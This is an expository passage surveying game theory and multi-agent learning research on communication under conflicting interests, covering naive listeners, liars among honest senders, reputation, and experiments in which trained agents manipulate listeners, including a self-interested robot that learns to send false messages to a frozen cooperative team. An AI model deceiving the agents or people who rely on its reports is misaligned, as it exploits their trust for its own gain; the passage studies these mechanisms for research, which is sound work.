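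People often cooperate after talking, even in a one-shot dilemma. Farrell and Rabin suggest that these people behave as if mutual cooperation had a psychological payoff, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. An agent that maximises only its numerical reward has no such payoff unless the designer adds one, so experiments with people may overstate how much promises can achieve between such agents.

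### Which listeners a sender can exploit

A listener that knows how the sender behaves and responds optimally cannot be consistently wrong in one direction. If a robot reports every corridor as finished, and half of all corridors are finished, its teammate learns to ignore the report and assume a 50% chance that the corridor is finished. In the scout's three-interval equilibrium, the teammate's average effort is 0.5, equal to the average amount of work, even though the scout would like it to be 0.55. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) describes this as a basic property of models with fully strategic players. The listener corrects for the bias, so the only effect of the conflict is that less information gets through.

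The conclusion that deception is impossible in equilibrium in such models depends on what counts as deception. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* defines lying and deception separately and finds both compatible with equilibrium. A listener's beliefs can be right on average and still be wrong after a particular message, to the sender's benefit. Optimal listening therefore rules out a persistent error in the sender's favour, but some lies can still succeed.

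A sender can shift a listener's actions in its favour on average only if the listener does not correct for the sender's incentives. Such a listener may be naive and take messages literally, or it may have a fixed policy, as in a frozen team whose members still respond to messages as they did when every sender was cooperative.

A teammate can do better by believing a biased scout than by correcting for the bias. If the teammate took every report literally, including reports slightly above 1, the scout would report x + b and get the effort it wanted. The teammate would lose b², or 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 in the best equilibrium for an optimal listener. The credulous teammate loses less at any bias below about 0.29. An optimal listener does worse because the scout anticipates its corrections, which makes the messages less precise. Credulity does serious harm when the agents' interests are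 far apart, as when two robots compete for the same corridor.

If a sender does not know which kind of listener it faces, it exaggerates more. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that a fraction α of listeners are naive, while the others know the sender's strategy and respond optimally. On a scale with no upper limit, they find an equilibrium in which the sender reports

x + b/α.

With b = 1/20 and α = 1/4, the scout adds 0.2 to the truth. A strategic teammate subtracts the 0.2 and learns x exactly, so its effort is 0.05 less than the scout wants. A naive teammate's effort is x + 0.2, which is 0.15 more than the scout wants. The scout gains nothing by exaggerating further, because the harm from the naive quarter (0.25 × 0.15) balances the benefit from the strategic three quarters (0.75 × 0.05).

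Naive listeners make messages more informative for everyone else, because a sender that exaggerates too much does worse when a naive listener believes it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, develop the case where the scale has no upper limit. If the scale has a limit, the sender runs out of room to exaggerate. Reports then reveal low states exactly, but reveal only which interval a high state falls in, as in the Crawford–Sobel model.

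Protecting naive listeners by warning them therefore shrinks the range of exact reports, because with fewer naive listeners the sender adds more to each report and reaches the top of the scale sooner. Reducing the sender's bias widens that range. Ottaviani and Squintani also compare their model with laboratory experiments on similar games, which consistently found inflated messages, more information conveyed than the fully rational theory predicts, and less informative messages at the top of the scale.

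### Liars among honest teammates

In a mixed team, a listener may not know whether a message comes from a cooperative or a self-interested agent, even if it responds optimally. Suppose a room is equally likely to be good (it has uncovered cells) or bad (it has none). One of ten senders, picked at random, knows which it is and sends a message. Cooperative senders tell the truth. A share q of the senders are self-interested. They earn 1 whenever the listener enters the room, and they always say "good".

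The listener hears a true "good" in half of all cases, because every sender says "good" when the room is good. It hears a false one in a fraction q/2 of cases. Its belief that the room is good after hearing "good" is therefore

(1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q).

After "bad" it is certain, since only a cooperative sender says "bad".

Suppose the listener earns 1 by entering a good room, loses 4 by entering a bad one, and earns nothing by staying out. It should then enter only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that the room is good. If a fraction q of senders are liars, its confidence after hearing "good" is 1/(1 + q), which falls below 80 per cent once more than a quarter of senders are liars. This limit depends heavily on the stakes. A listener that needs 90 per cent confidence stops trusting "good" at one liar in nine, and one that needs 99 per cent stops at about one in a hundred.

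| Liars among ten senders | Belief after "good" | Gain per message to a listener that needs 80% | Share of mixed listeners that trust "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 0.30 | 82% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.10 | 67% |
| 3 | 77% | 0 | 54% |
| 5 | 67% | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The liar gets its influence from its honest teammates. If the listener knew that a message came from a self-interested sender, "good" would leave its belief at 50 per cent and it would stay out. The same word raises the belief to 91 per cent when it comes from an unidentified member of a team with one liar in ten. It is reasonable for the listener to enter, because "good" is true ten times out of eleven. In the eleventh case, the listener holds a false belief that benefits the sender, so the sender has deceived it.

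A listener can keep trusting messages after liars have removed most of their value. The gain per message is 0.5 − 2q, where q is the fraction of senders who lie, so one liar in ten removes 40 per cent of the benefit and two remove 80 per cent. An observer who checked only whether agents still acted on messages would see no change until there were three liars.

Each additional liar also makes lying less valuable for the others. If all listeners need 80 per cent confidence to act on "good", they all act on it when there are one or two liars, and none do when there are three. If listeners differ, the decline is more gradual. The last column of the table assumes that the confidence they need is spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, so a share (1 − q)/(1 + q) of them trust the message. A single liar can then influence 82 per cent of listeners, but when there are five liars, each can influence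 only a third. The cooperative senders also lose influence, even when they truthfully report a good room.

Credibility therefore works like the shared stock of apples in the harvesting game: all the senders rely on it, and each lie leaves less for everyone. Suppose five of the ten senders are self-interested. If each of them lied about only half of the bad rooms, the listener would still be 80 per cent confident after hearing "good", which is just enough for it to enter. But as long as the listener enters after "good", each self-interested sender earns more by saying it every time. They all do so, the listener's confidence drops to 67 per cent, and it stops entering.

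The cooperative senders in this calculation tell the truth, whereas the financial analysts in Morgan and Stocken (2003), *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, choose their messages strategically, and investors do not know whether an analyst's incentives match their own. Morgan and Stocken find that any doubt about the incentives makes it impossible for analysts to reveal all their information. Under certain conditions, an analyst with matching incentives can credibly convey bad news, but never good news. The reason is much the same as for the two messages about the room. An analyst who wants to push the price up has no reason to imitate an honest colleague who reports bad news, so investors can believe bad news.

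*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) models senders who may always tell the truth and listeners who may always believe them. In this model, a strategic listener may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. Suppose a room has between 1 and 5 uncovered cells, each number equally likely. Three quarters of senders report the true number and the rest always report 5. A strategic listener that knows this believes a report of 4, but after a report of 5 its best estimate is only 3.75. A self-interested sender that wants the estimate to be as high as possible still reports 5 if more than a fifth of listeners are naive, because the average estimate after a report of 5 is then above 4.

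A few honest senders and naive listeners can help a team avoid babbling, even where babbling would be an equilibrium if every agent were self-interested. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a result by Chen for a version of the model in which players can also exchange messages that every listener treats strategically. In this version, as honest and naive players become rare, the outcome approaches the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium with the most intervals.

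### Repeated messages and reputation

If the same sender reports many times and the listener later discovers the truth, a lie can cost the sender its future influence. Suppose a listener knows that a sender is self-interested but trusts it until the first lie, and ignores it from then on. When the room is bad, lying earns the sender 1 now and nothing afterwards. Telling the truth earns nothing now, but the sender can expect to earn 0.5 in each later round, because half of the rooms are good. With a discount factor γ, those later earnings are worth

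0.5γ/(1 − γ),

which is more than 1 if γ is above 2/3. A sufficiently patient sender then tells the truth without caring about the listener at all. With γ = 0.9 its reputation is worth 4.5, so it would still lie if a single lie paid more than that.

This arrangement fails if both agents know which round is the last. The sender has no reputation to protect in that round, so it would lie and the listener would ignore it. Since the sender can't influence the listener in the last round, it has no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

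Uncertainty about the sender can prevent the collapse. Suppose there are three rounds, γ is 0.9, and the listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the sender is self-interested. In the final round the listener will still act on "good" from a sender with a clean record, which gives a self-interested sender a reason to keep its record clean. If the first room is bad, it earns 1 by lying immediately. If it tells the truth, it can expect about 1.3 from the next two rounds, even though it will lie about the first bad room it sees in them. It therefore behaves exactly like a cooperative sender in the first round.

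*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this pattern for a listener that must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it eventually benefits from using that reputation to deceive the listener. Accurate reports benefit the listener while they last, but they can be worthless as evidence about the sender's motives, as in the first round of the example, where both kinds of sender tell the truth. An accurate report reveals more about motives when the sender would have gained more from lying than its future influence was worth.

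Repetition can also make a promise self-committing. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which proposes that both restrict their output as long as neither cheats. If the firms are patient enough, each does best by keeping to the agreement when it expects the other to. The proposal is still not self-signalling, because a firm that planned to cheat would also want its rival to accept. An offer to contribute as long as the others do has the same weakness, so the listener may lose one round's contribution before it discovers the cheating.

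Reputation can keep a sender honest only if the listener can tell who sent each message and later learn whether it was true. On an anonymous channel, a false report damages the whole team's reputation, and the liar bears only part of the loss.

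## What pairs of agents learn when their interests partly conflict

Game theorists ask which ways of using a given set of messages are equilibria, while researchers who train agents ask whether the agents will learn a useful code at all. Garrido-Merchán treats these as the central questions of two fields that study the same channel. The answers can differ because training may never reach an informative equilibrium that exists, and agents that are still learning may exchange information that no equilibrium would support. Experiments with pairs of agents have produced evidence of both.

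### Negotiating over a pool of items

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each round starts with 0 to 5 of each item, and each agent has its own private value, from 0 to 10, for one unit of each. The agents take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the round, or making a new one. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because if the agents knew which turn was last, one could wait and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

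The agents' interests conflict only in part. If one values peppers at 8 and cherries at 1, and the other values them the other way around, both gain from a division that gives each what it prefers. At least one of them needs to know something about the other's values to find that division.

Cao and colleagues tested two channels. The proposal channel let each agent see the other's proposals, which were binding because accepting one put it into effect. The other channel was cheap talk, with messages of up to six symbols from an alphabet of 11. With only cheap talk, the proposals still determined the division but were hidden, so agents had to accept or refuse offers they could not see. Self-interested agents each received the value of their own items. In cooperative pairs, both agents received the sum of the two values.

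| Channel | Self-interested pair: share of best joint reward | Cooperative pair: share of best joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals only | 0.81–0.95 (middle half of results) | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

When self-interested agents could see each other's proposals, they learned to bargain. Each got more than half of the total value it placed on the pool, but less than it first proposed for itself. The final reward was lower than the opening proposal by 0.24 for one agent and 0.18 for the other, on a scale where 1 is the value of the whole pool.

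Cheap talk did not help self-interested agents. The two agents alternated between taking everything and getting nothing, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from the messages and the item pool. For self-interested pairs, it was right 21 per cent of the time for one agent and 25 per cent for the other, against 20 per cent with the messages blanked out. In cooperative pairs, the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, so the classifier recovered 81 per cent of the second agent's values but only 26 per cent of the first agent's.

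Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and cited the Crawford–Sobel model in support. But that model rules out informative communication only when the conflict is large, and they did not measure how large it was in their game. The conclusion also fits poorly with their finding that self-interested pairs scored 0.74 with cheap talk and 0.23 without a channel when every round allowed the full ten turns. The higher score does not prove that the symbols carried information, but it makes the negative result look less general.

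In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten partners, some cooperative and some self-interested, and then tested it with the cooperative ones. When the community had one cooperative partner and only the proposal channel was open, a self-interested agent that moved first received 81 per cent of its maximum reward if it could not tell its partners apart and 96 per cent if it could. With only cheap talk, it received 97 per cent either way. It could do this without deceiving anyone, because a partner rewarded for the sum of both agents' values loses little by handing over items that the other agent also wants.

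### A conflict of adjustable size

Noukhovitch and colleagues built a game in which they could set exactly how much the agents' interests conflict. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle. The listener's target lies b degrees further round, but the listener sees only the sender's message, which is one symbol from a vocabulary of 64 to 256. The listener picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

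The agents want the same point at b = 0 and opposite points at b = 180, where each degree cut from one agent's loss adds a degree to the other's, so their losses always add up to 180. Without communication the listener can only guess, and each agent loses 90 degrees on average. The lowest possible combined loss is b, which the agents get from any point on the shorter arc between their targets. Perfect information could therefore reduce their combined loss by 180 − b degrees.

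Each agent learned only from its own loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the sender with a policy gradient. They did not pass the listener's gradient back to the sender, a common alternative, because that would have let the sender learn directly from the listener's policy. They tried seven values of b, 30 degrees apart, and searched 100 training configurations for each.

The lowest combined loss rose with the bias b. The agents exchanged useful information at biases below 120 degrees. At 120 degrees the exchange became chaotic and negligible, and at 180 degrees it disappeared. These are the best results from a search, so they show that ordinary training can produce communication under conflict, but not how often it will.

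Communication may have failed where it did because the sender had nothing to gain from it. If the listener learns to find its own target exactly, the sender loses b. Without communication it loses 90 degrees, so it gains from communicating only if b is below 90. When b is 120 degrees, both agents could benefit by splitting the difference and losing 60 each, but a self-interested listener with good information has no reason to choose the midpoint.

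Noukhovitch and colleagues compared their results with the Crawford–Sobel model but did not work out the equilibria of their own game. The scout robot calculation in the previous section can be adapted to that game. An informative equilibrium would divide the circle into arcs, with one message for each, and the sender would have to be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages at every boundary. Each arc would have to be 4b shorter than the one before it, going round in the direction of the listener's bias. On a line, the arcs' equivalents can shrink this way until the space runs out. On a circle, the last arc borders the first, so the first would also have to be shorter than the last, which is impossible. If the listener answers each message with one definite point, as it did here, no equilibrium is informative for any b above zero.

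The trained agents communicated anyway because they were not in equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that their agents generally never settled on one policy, although their losses stayed low. At 30 degrees, the agents exchanged a good deal of information, even though equilibrium analysis alone would have predicted babbling.

### Information that benefits only one side

A low combined loss does not mean that both agents gained from communicating. At b = 120, if the listener always finds its target, it loses nothing and the sender loses 120 degrees, which is 30 more than the sender would lose without the channel. A fair compromise in which each agent loses 60 degrees has the same combined loss.

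This happened when Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with continuous messages, each a number drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance the sender produced. The combined losses looked better than with discrete symbols, but at biases of 120 and 150 degrees the listener did almost as well as possible while the sender's loss was usually close to b. Very few of the 100 configurations left the sender better off than it would have been without communicating. The sender's messages leaked information that the listener could exploit, but the sender had not learned to inform the listener in any useful sense.

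Noukhovitch and colleagues reserve "communication" for exchanges that benefit both agents and call one-sided exchanges "manipulation". They take the distinction from research on animal signals, where either the sender or the receiver can exploit the other. Their definition of manipulation is broader than adversarial communication because it includes cases where the receiver benefits at the sender's expense.

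When the sender learned the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance, manipulation became much rarer and the losses were more evenly divided, even at 120 degrees, so continuous messages alone did not cause the problem. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the original sender was harder to optimise. A sender that learns poorly can thus reveal information against its own interests, and an observer who judged its objective from its messages would mistake it for a cooperative agent.

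To choose between training configurations, Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend summing the squares of the two agents' losses, which favours an even split. At b = 120, the compromise scores 60² + 60² = 7,200 and the one-sided outcome scores 120² = 14,400. Two agents that do not communicate score 90² + 90² = 16,200, so the measure still ranks this manipulation above no communication. For this reason, they call the measure a heuristic and advise researchers to compare each agent's loss with its loss without communication.

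### Why one negotiator stayed silent

The same check helps explain the failed negotiations. When Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment by Cao and colleagues, self-interested agents again divided the items fairly when they could see each other's proposals. Without a communication channel, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, and adding cheap talk did not change this. Cao and colleagues had found a roughly even, though unstable, split with cheap talk, but Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce it even with the original researchers' help.

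To test whether the agents had failed because inventing a code is hard, Noukhovitch and colleagues made each agent's message a copy of its own proposal. The agent learned only which of the three numbers to hide. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, while the first learned to hide everything. The first agent won without communication and got less when proposals were visible, so hiding them was its best policy.

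The first agent was therefore withholding information, rather than stuck in a babbling outcome that better training could have fixed. The experiment separates the two explanations because it makes informative messages trivially easy to learn and also shows what the sender would lose by sending them.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how a round ends, so that an agent accepted a proposal by repeating it. The first agent could no longer rely on the second to accept an offer without seeing it. Both agents now did badly without a channel and better with cheap talk, although the total reward remained low and the learning somewhat unstable. Their objectives were as self-interested as before, but the first agent no longer benefited from silence. A designer cannot expect an agent to use a new channel if it already does best without communicating.

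### Signalling, listening and influence

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) reviewed the measures researchers used to detect communication between agents. They found that most detected only positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender sees or does, and not positive listening, where messages change what the listener does. They also showed that relying on such measures can be misleading.

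In their experiment, two self-interested agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. A payoff table, redrawn at random every round and visible to both, determined their rewards. The messages appeared meaningful by a common measure, speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Speaker consistency was 0.20 in games with two actions per agent and 0.51 in games with four, compared with less than 0.01 for random messages.

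However, changing the message had almost no effect on the listener's action in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 98 per cent of the four-action games. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing their messages with random symbols before delivery. Speaker consistency stayed about the same, although no listener could have learned anything from the original messages.

The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so whatever distinguished its actions also tended to distinguish its messages. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for messages, speaker consistency in the two-action games fell to 0.03. The agents also had little reason to listen, because the visible payoffs already let them predict each other's actions about as well as the messages did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents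 with private information, but it shows that a message can predict its sender's behaviour without being communication.

Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening by intervention. The causal influence of communication holds the rest of the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message m in turn, and records how the listener's probability of each action a changes. If the sender uses message m with probability p(m), the influence is

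Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the probability of the action averaged over the messages. Calculating this separately for each situation matters. If a sender truthfully announces its move, and the listener's best reply is sometimes left and sometimes right depending on the payoffs, an average over all games may show no relation between message and reply even though the listener always responds.

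When interests conflict, high influence does not show that either agent benefits, because it measures only how strongly the listener reacts. The listener in the earlier example earns 1 by entering a good room and loses 4 by entering a bad one. Half the rooms are good, and it enters whenever it hears "good". A truthful sender has an influence of one bit and earns the listener 0.5 per message. A sender that says "good" only about bad rooms also has an influence of one bit, but the listener loses 2 per message. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore argue that a test for communication between competitors should also require that both agents benefit.

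### A causal definition of deception

Influence and losses together can show that a message harmed a listener, but not that the sender deceived it. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception using a causal model of a game, which lets an analyst change one part of the game and work out how the agents would respond. A sender deceives a listener about a statement if it intentionally causes the listener to believe the statement, the statement is false, and the sender does not believe it.

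Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour so that the definitions can apply to a trained network. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. A sender intends an effect if the effect is part of the reason for its policy, meaning that some other policy would have served the sender just as well if the effect had been guaranteed anyway.

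Under this definition, a robot deceives a teammate if it reports that a corridor is finished, knowing that it isn't, to keep the teammate away. If something else were certain to keep the teammate away, the false report would gain the sender nothing. The robot with a faulty sensor again does not deceive, because it acts as though its own report were true. A robot also does not deceive a second teammate that overhears the report if that teammate's reaction doesn't affect the sender's reward.

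Our working definition of deception requires the sender to benefit from the listener's false belief, whereas Ward and colleagues require the sender to intend that belief. The two definitions usually agree for an agent trained on its own reward, because training reinforces a message for the reward it brings. They differ when the sender benefits by accident, which counts as deception only under the working definition. Neither definition covers the listener that exploited the continuous messages on the circle, because no agent there held a false belief.

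### Training aids for communication

Some researchers give self-interested agents an added incentive to communicate. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) give an agent extra reward for its causal influence on others. According to Noukhovitch and colleagues, agents in sequential social dilemmas learned to communicate effectively with this reward, but results without it were weak.

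A bonus for influence can make lying less attractive, though only indirectly. Take a sender that earns 1 whenever the listener enters the room, plus a bonus β for each bit of influence. As long as the listener trusts it, saying "good" every time earns 1 but no bonus, because a message that never varies carries no influence. If it says "good" with probability p, it earns

p + βH(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is highest when p/(1 − p) = 2^(1/β). For any finite bonus p is above one half, so the sender still says "good" more often than it is true.

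A listener that needs 80 per cent confidence will keep entering only if p is at most 0.625, which means the sender lies about no more than a quarter of the bad rooms. The bonus must then be at least 1.36 per bit, more than the sender earns from an entry. But the bonus depends only on how often the sender says "good", not on which rooms it calls good. The listener gives the sender a reason to tell the truth, because it will stop responding if the messages are unreliable, and the sender will then lose the bonus.

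The method therefore assumes that the listener is free to learn to ignore bad messages, and that someone can calculate how it would have responded to a different message, using its policy or a model of it. Because the sender also maximises the bonus, it is no longer purely self-interested.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, add one training objective that pushes the sender to use different messages in different situations and another that pushes the listener to let messages affect its actions. These objectives help when neither agent has a reason to start using the channel until the other does. However, the designer must control both agents' training and already know that listening is worthwhile. When the sender's interests conflict with the listener's, pressure to listen weakens the protection the listener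 would get from being free to ignore messages.

A claim that self-interested agents communicate without such aids also depends on whether the agents' interests conflicted. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) introduced IC3Net, in which each agent has its own reward and a gate that controls when it communicates, and reported results for cooperative, mixed and competitive tasks. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the agents in the mixed setting were not competing, and that opponents shared the same network parameters. With shared parameters, an update based on the listener's reward also changes the part of the network that produces the sender's messages, so training cannot produce a purely self-interested sender. They add that the agents in the competitive setting essentially did not communicate. IC3Net may be a good method for controlling when agents communicate, but its results in the mixed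 setting do not show that agents with conflicting interests learn to inform each other.

### A theory of learning senders

These experiments leave open whether communication out of equilibrium occurs only with particular networks. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) prove results about a simpler learner in a version of the Crawford–Sobel game with K evenly spaced states between 0 and 1 and K messages.

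Their sender keeps an estimate Q(x, m) of its payoff from sending message m in state x. After each round it moves the estimate for the message it sent a little towards the payoff it received. It usually chooses messages with high estimates, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. The listener knows the sender's current policy, but not whether a given message was chosen at random. It always responds with the average state for that message, and does not try to influence what the sender learns. The results also hold if the listener has to learn, as long as it learns faster than the sender.

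When the sender and listener have identical interests, babbling does not last. If chance makes one message slightly more common in some state, the listener's response to it moves slightly towards that state. The message then earns a higher reward in that state and a lower one in distant states, and learning strengthens the difference. Calvano and colleagues prove that any policy the sender settles on must achieve most of the benefit of full information. For 21 states the minimum is 98 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

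Full revelation is nevertheless hard to reach, because random messages make the listener cautious. If the sender is otherwise truthful, the listener's response to the message for state x is

(1 − ε)x + ε/2,

which lies between x and the overall average of one half. With ε = 0.1 and 21 states, the message for 0.10 produces an action of 0.14, while the message for 0.05 produces 0.095. A sender in state 0.10 that wants an action of 0.10 does better with the false message. In this case the sender exaggerates even though it shares the listener's goal, to compensate for the listener's caution. In 1,000 simulated runs from each starting point, the sender never ended with full revelation, even when it started there, although its final policies captured between 98 and 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

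Calvano and colleagues prove that when the sender wants a higher action than the listener does, and this bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, learning never settles. It could settle only near an equilibrium, and they show that it cannot settle on any. An equilibrium groups states together, which leaves some messages unused except by random choice. Because such a message could have come from any state, the listener responds to it with an action near one half. A sender with a bias of b wants that action when the state is near one half minus b, so it switches to the unused message and the grouping breaks up. If the sender instead spreads each group over several messages, small differences between the messages grow and the arrangement is again unstable.

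The proof does not show how informative the changing messages are, so Calvano and colleagues ran simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The sender used the same message for all the highest states. For lower states, its messages revealed the state almost exactly, but their meanings kept changing. In each state the sender learned to use the message for a slightly higher one. This eventually freed the lowest message for states near the middle, and the process started again. On average, both agents did better than in the best equilibrium.

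The exchange of information seen on the circle therefore also occurs in a second game. In both, a sender that keeps adjusting gives the listener more information than a fully strategic sender could credibly convey, because each time the listener corrects for an exaggeration, learning moves the sender away from it. The evidence is weaker for large conflicts of interest. When the bias is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium of the original model. The theorem still rules out a stable outcome there, but the simulations do not cover biases that large.

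When Calvano and colleagues reduced the sender's experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always reached full revelation if interests were identical, but earned less than with a faster reduction if they conflicted. A designer who does not know whether the interests match therefore cannot tell which schedule is best.

For mixed teams, the most important assumption is that the listener keeps up with the sender. Calvano and colleagues mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both agents learned by reinforcement and still exchanged substantial information. They conjecture that if the listener lags, the sender will adapt to outdated responses, its messages will become more extreme, and communication may collapse into babbling. Their theorems do not cover a listener with a fixed policy, which is the extreme case of such a lag.

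## One self-interested agent in a trained cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, replaced one member with a self-interested agent, and let only the new agent learn. Its teammates had stopped learning, so they could not correct for changes in its messages. The new agent more than doubled its own score in each of three tasks by sending messages. These messages were false, although its training objective contained no term for falsehood or harm.

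### From observation to action

The agents choose their actions with a graph neural network, in which each robot is a node and a link joins any two robots within communication range. At every time step, each robot first passes its local map, which shows nearby obstacles and the cells it has covered itself, through a convolutional network. The output is a list of numbers, xᵢ, that encodes what robot i has observed, and the robot sends it as its first message. The meaning of these numbers is learned in training rather than set by the designers.

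The encodings then travel over several hops. Let X be a table with one robot's encoding in each row, and let S be a table with a 1 in row i and column j if robot j can send to robot i, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying S by X gives every robot the sum of its neighbours' encodings, and multiplying by S again passes those sums one hop further. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, with A and C out of each other's range. After one hop, A has B's encoding. After two hops, A has the sum of C's encoding and its own, because B passes on what it received from both.

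Robot i multiplies what it has from each hop k by a table of learned weights Hₖ, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function σ:

xᵢ′ = σ(Σₖ [SᵏX]ᵢ Hₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, K.

Hop 0 is the robot's own encoding. The network can repeat this operation in several layers. Finally, a small network converts xᵢ′ into a probability for each of five actions: waiting and moving in each of four directions.

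Summing the encodings hides what each neighbour contributed, so a listener cannot easily discount any one of them. A newcomer therefore gets the same trust as the honest robot it replaced, much like the unidentified liar among ten senders.

The cooperative robots all share one set of weights, but Blumenkamp and Prorok's formula allows each agent to have its own. A self-interested robot added to the team can therefore have its own encoder, Hₖ and action network while its messages travel over the same links. Researchers had usually modelled self-interested agents as separate learning systems, which ruled out a differentiable channel between them.

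During training, each agent also has a critic, a network that takes the whole state as input and predicts that agent's return. The algorithm uses these predictions to calculate advantages. The trained agents act without their critics.

### Two gradients

Let z stand for all the robots' observations and πʲ(aʲ | z) for the probability that robot j takes its action aʲ. The cooperative robots share the parameters θᶜ, and the newcomer has the parameters θⁿ. The two updates are

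cooperative: the average of Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) · Σᵢ Aⁱ, applied to θᶜ;

self-interested: the average of Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) · Aⁿ, applied to θⁿ.

In both updates, the sum over j covers the actions of every robot in the team, and only the advantages differ.

The cooperative robots also have local rewards, since each earns a unit only for cells it reaches first. They cooperate because their training objective adds those rewards together. The objective therefore determines whether an agent is selfish, and a designer cannot infer that any agent is self-interested just because every agent has a local reward.

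In the self-interested update, the term for j = n adjusts the newcomer's own movements. The other terms concern its teammates' actions, which depend on θⁿ only through the newcomer's messages. If m is the newcomer's message, each of these terms has the form

∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) = (∂ log πʲ / ∂m) · (∂m / ∂θⁿ).

The first factor is how the probability of the teammate's action changes with the message, and the second is how the message changes with the newcomer's parameters. If a teammate happens to turn away from a corridor and the newcomer then earns more than its critic predicted, the update changes the message to make the teammate more likely to turn away next time. If the sum covered only the newcomer's own action, its messages would change only as a by-product of learning to move.

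Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that this update converges to a local maximum of the newcomer's expected return, under standard conditions such as sufficiently slow learning. The proof relies on the sum of the logarithms being the logarithm of the joint policy. The algorithm can therefore treat the team as a single agent that earns the newcomer's reward, while adjusting only the newcomer's parameters. The experiments used a variant of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change a policy, so the proof applies to an idealised version of the algorithm tested.

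Calculating ∂ log πʲ / ∂m requires access to the internals of the teammates' networks during training. An outsider that could only watch how the team moved would have to find useful messages by trial and error.

### One contested cell

A small example shows when this update produces a lie. Suppose one uncovered cell remains, a teammate is one step away from it, and the sender is two steps away. The sender reports its confidence that the cell is already covered as a number m between 0 and 1. The truthful report is 0. The teammate has a fixed policy and enters the cell with probability 0.9 − 0.8m. The sender always heads for the cell and, if the teammate stays away, covers it one step later than the teammate would have. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value used in the coverage experiments, the cell is worth 1 to the teammate and 0.9 to the sender.

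The sender's expected reward is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it tells the truth and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it reports m = 1. Reporting m = 1 lowers the team's expected total from 0.99 to 0.91 because an agent covers the cell later on average.

The gradient leads the sender to this lie even if it starts out truthful. At m = 0, the teammate stays away one time in ten. When it does, the sender earns 0.9, which is 0.81 more than expected, and the derivative of the log-probability of staying away is 0.8/0.1 = 8. In the other nine cases the sender earns 0.09 less than expected, and the derivative for entering is −0.8/0.9. The average is

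0.1 × 8 × 0.81 + 0.9 × (−0.8/0.9) × (−0.09) = 0.72,

so the update raises m. If the calculation uses the sum of both robots' advantages instead, the average is −0.08 and the update keeps m at 0. The derivatives of the teammate's policy are the same in both calculations.

Now suppose a wall separates two uncovered cells, one that only the sender can reach and one that only the teammate can reach. The distances are the same as before, and the sender again reports on the teammate's cell.

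| | One contested cell | Two separate cells |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's return if truthful | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Sender's return if it lies | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Team's return if the sender is truthful | 0.99 | 1.80 |
| Team's return if the sender lies | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The lie harms the team ten times as much when the cells are separate, but the sender gains nothing from it, so its average gradient is zero. The harm a message does is therefore a poor predictor of whether a self-interested agent will learn to send it. An attacker, by contrast, would gain more from lying when the cells are separate.

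### Three tasks

Blumenkamp and Prorok ran the experiment on three tasks. The first is the coverage problem with six robots and randomly placed obstacles. They trained the cooperative team for 20 million time steps, then replaced one robot and trained only the replacement for another 40 million.

The second task, split coverage, also has six robots on a 24 by 24 grid. A line of obstacles with a one-cell gap divides the grid in half. All the robots start on the left, but only cells on the right earn a reward. The team trained for 2 million steps and the newcomer for 15 million.

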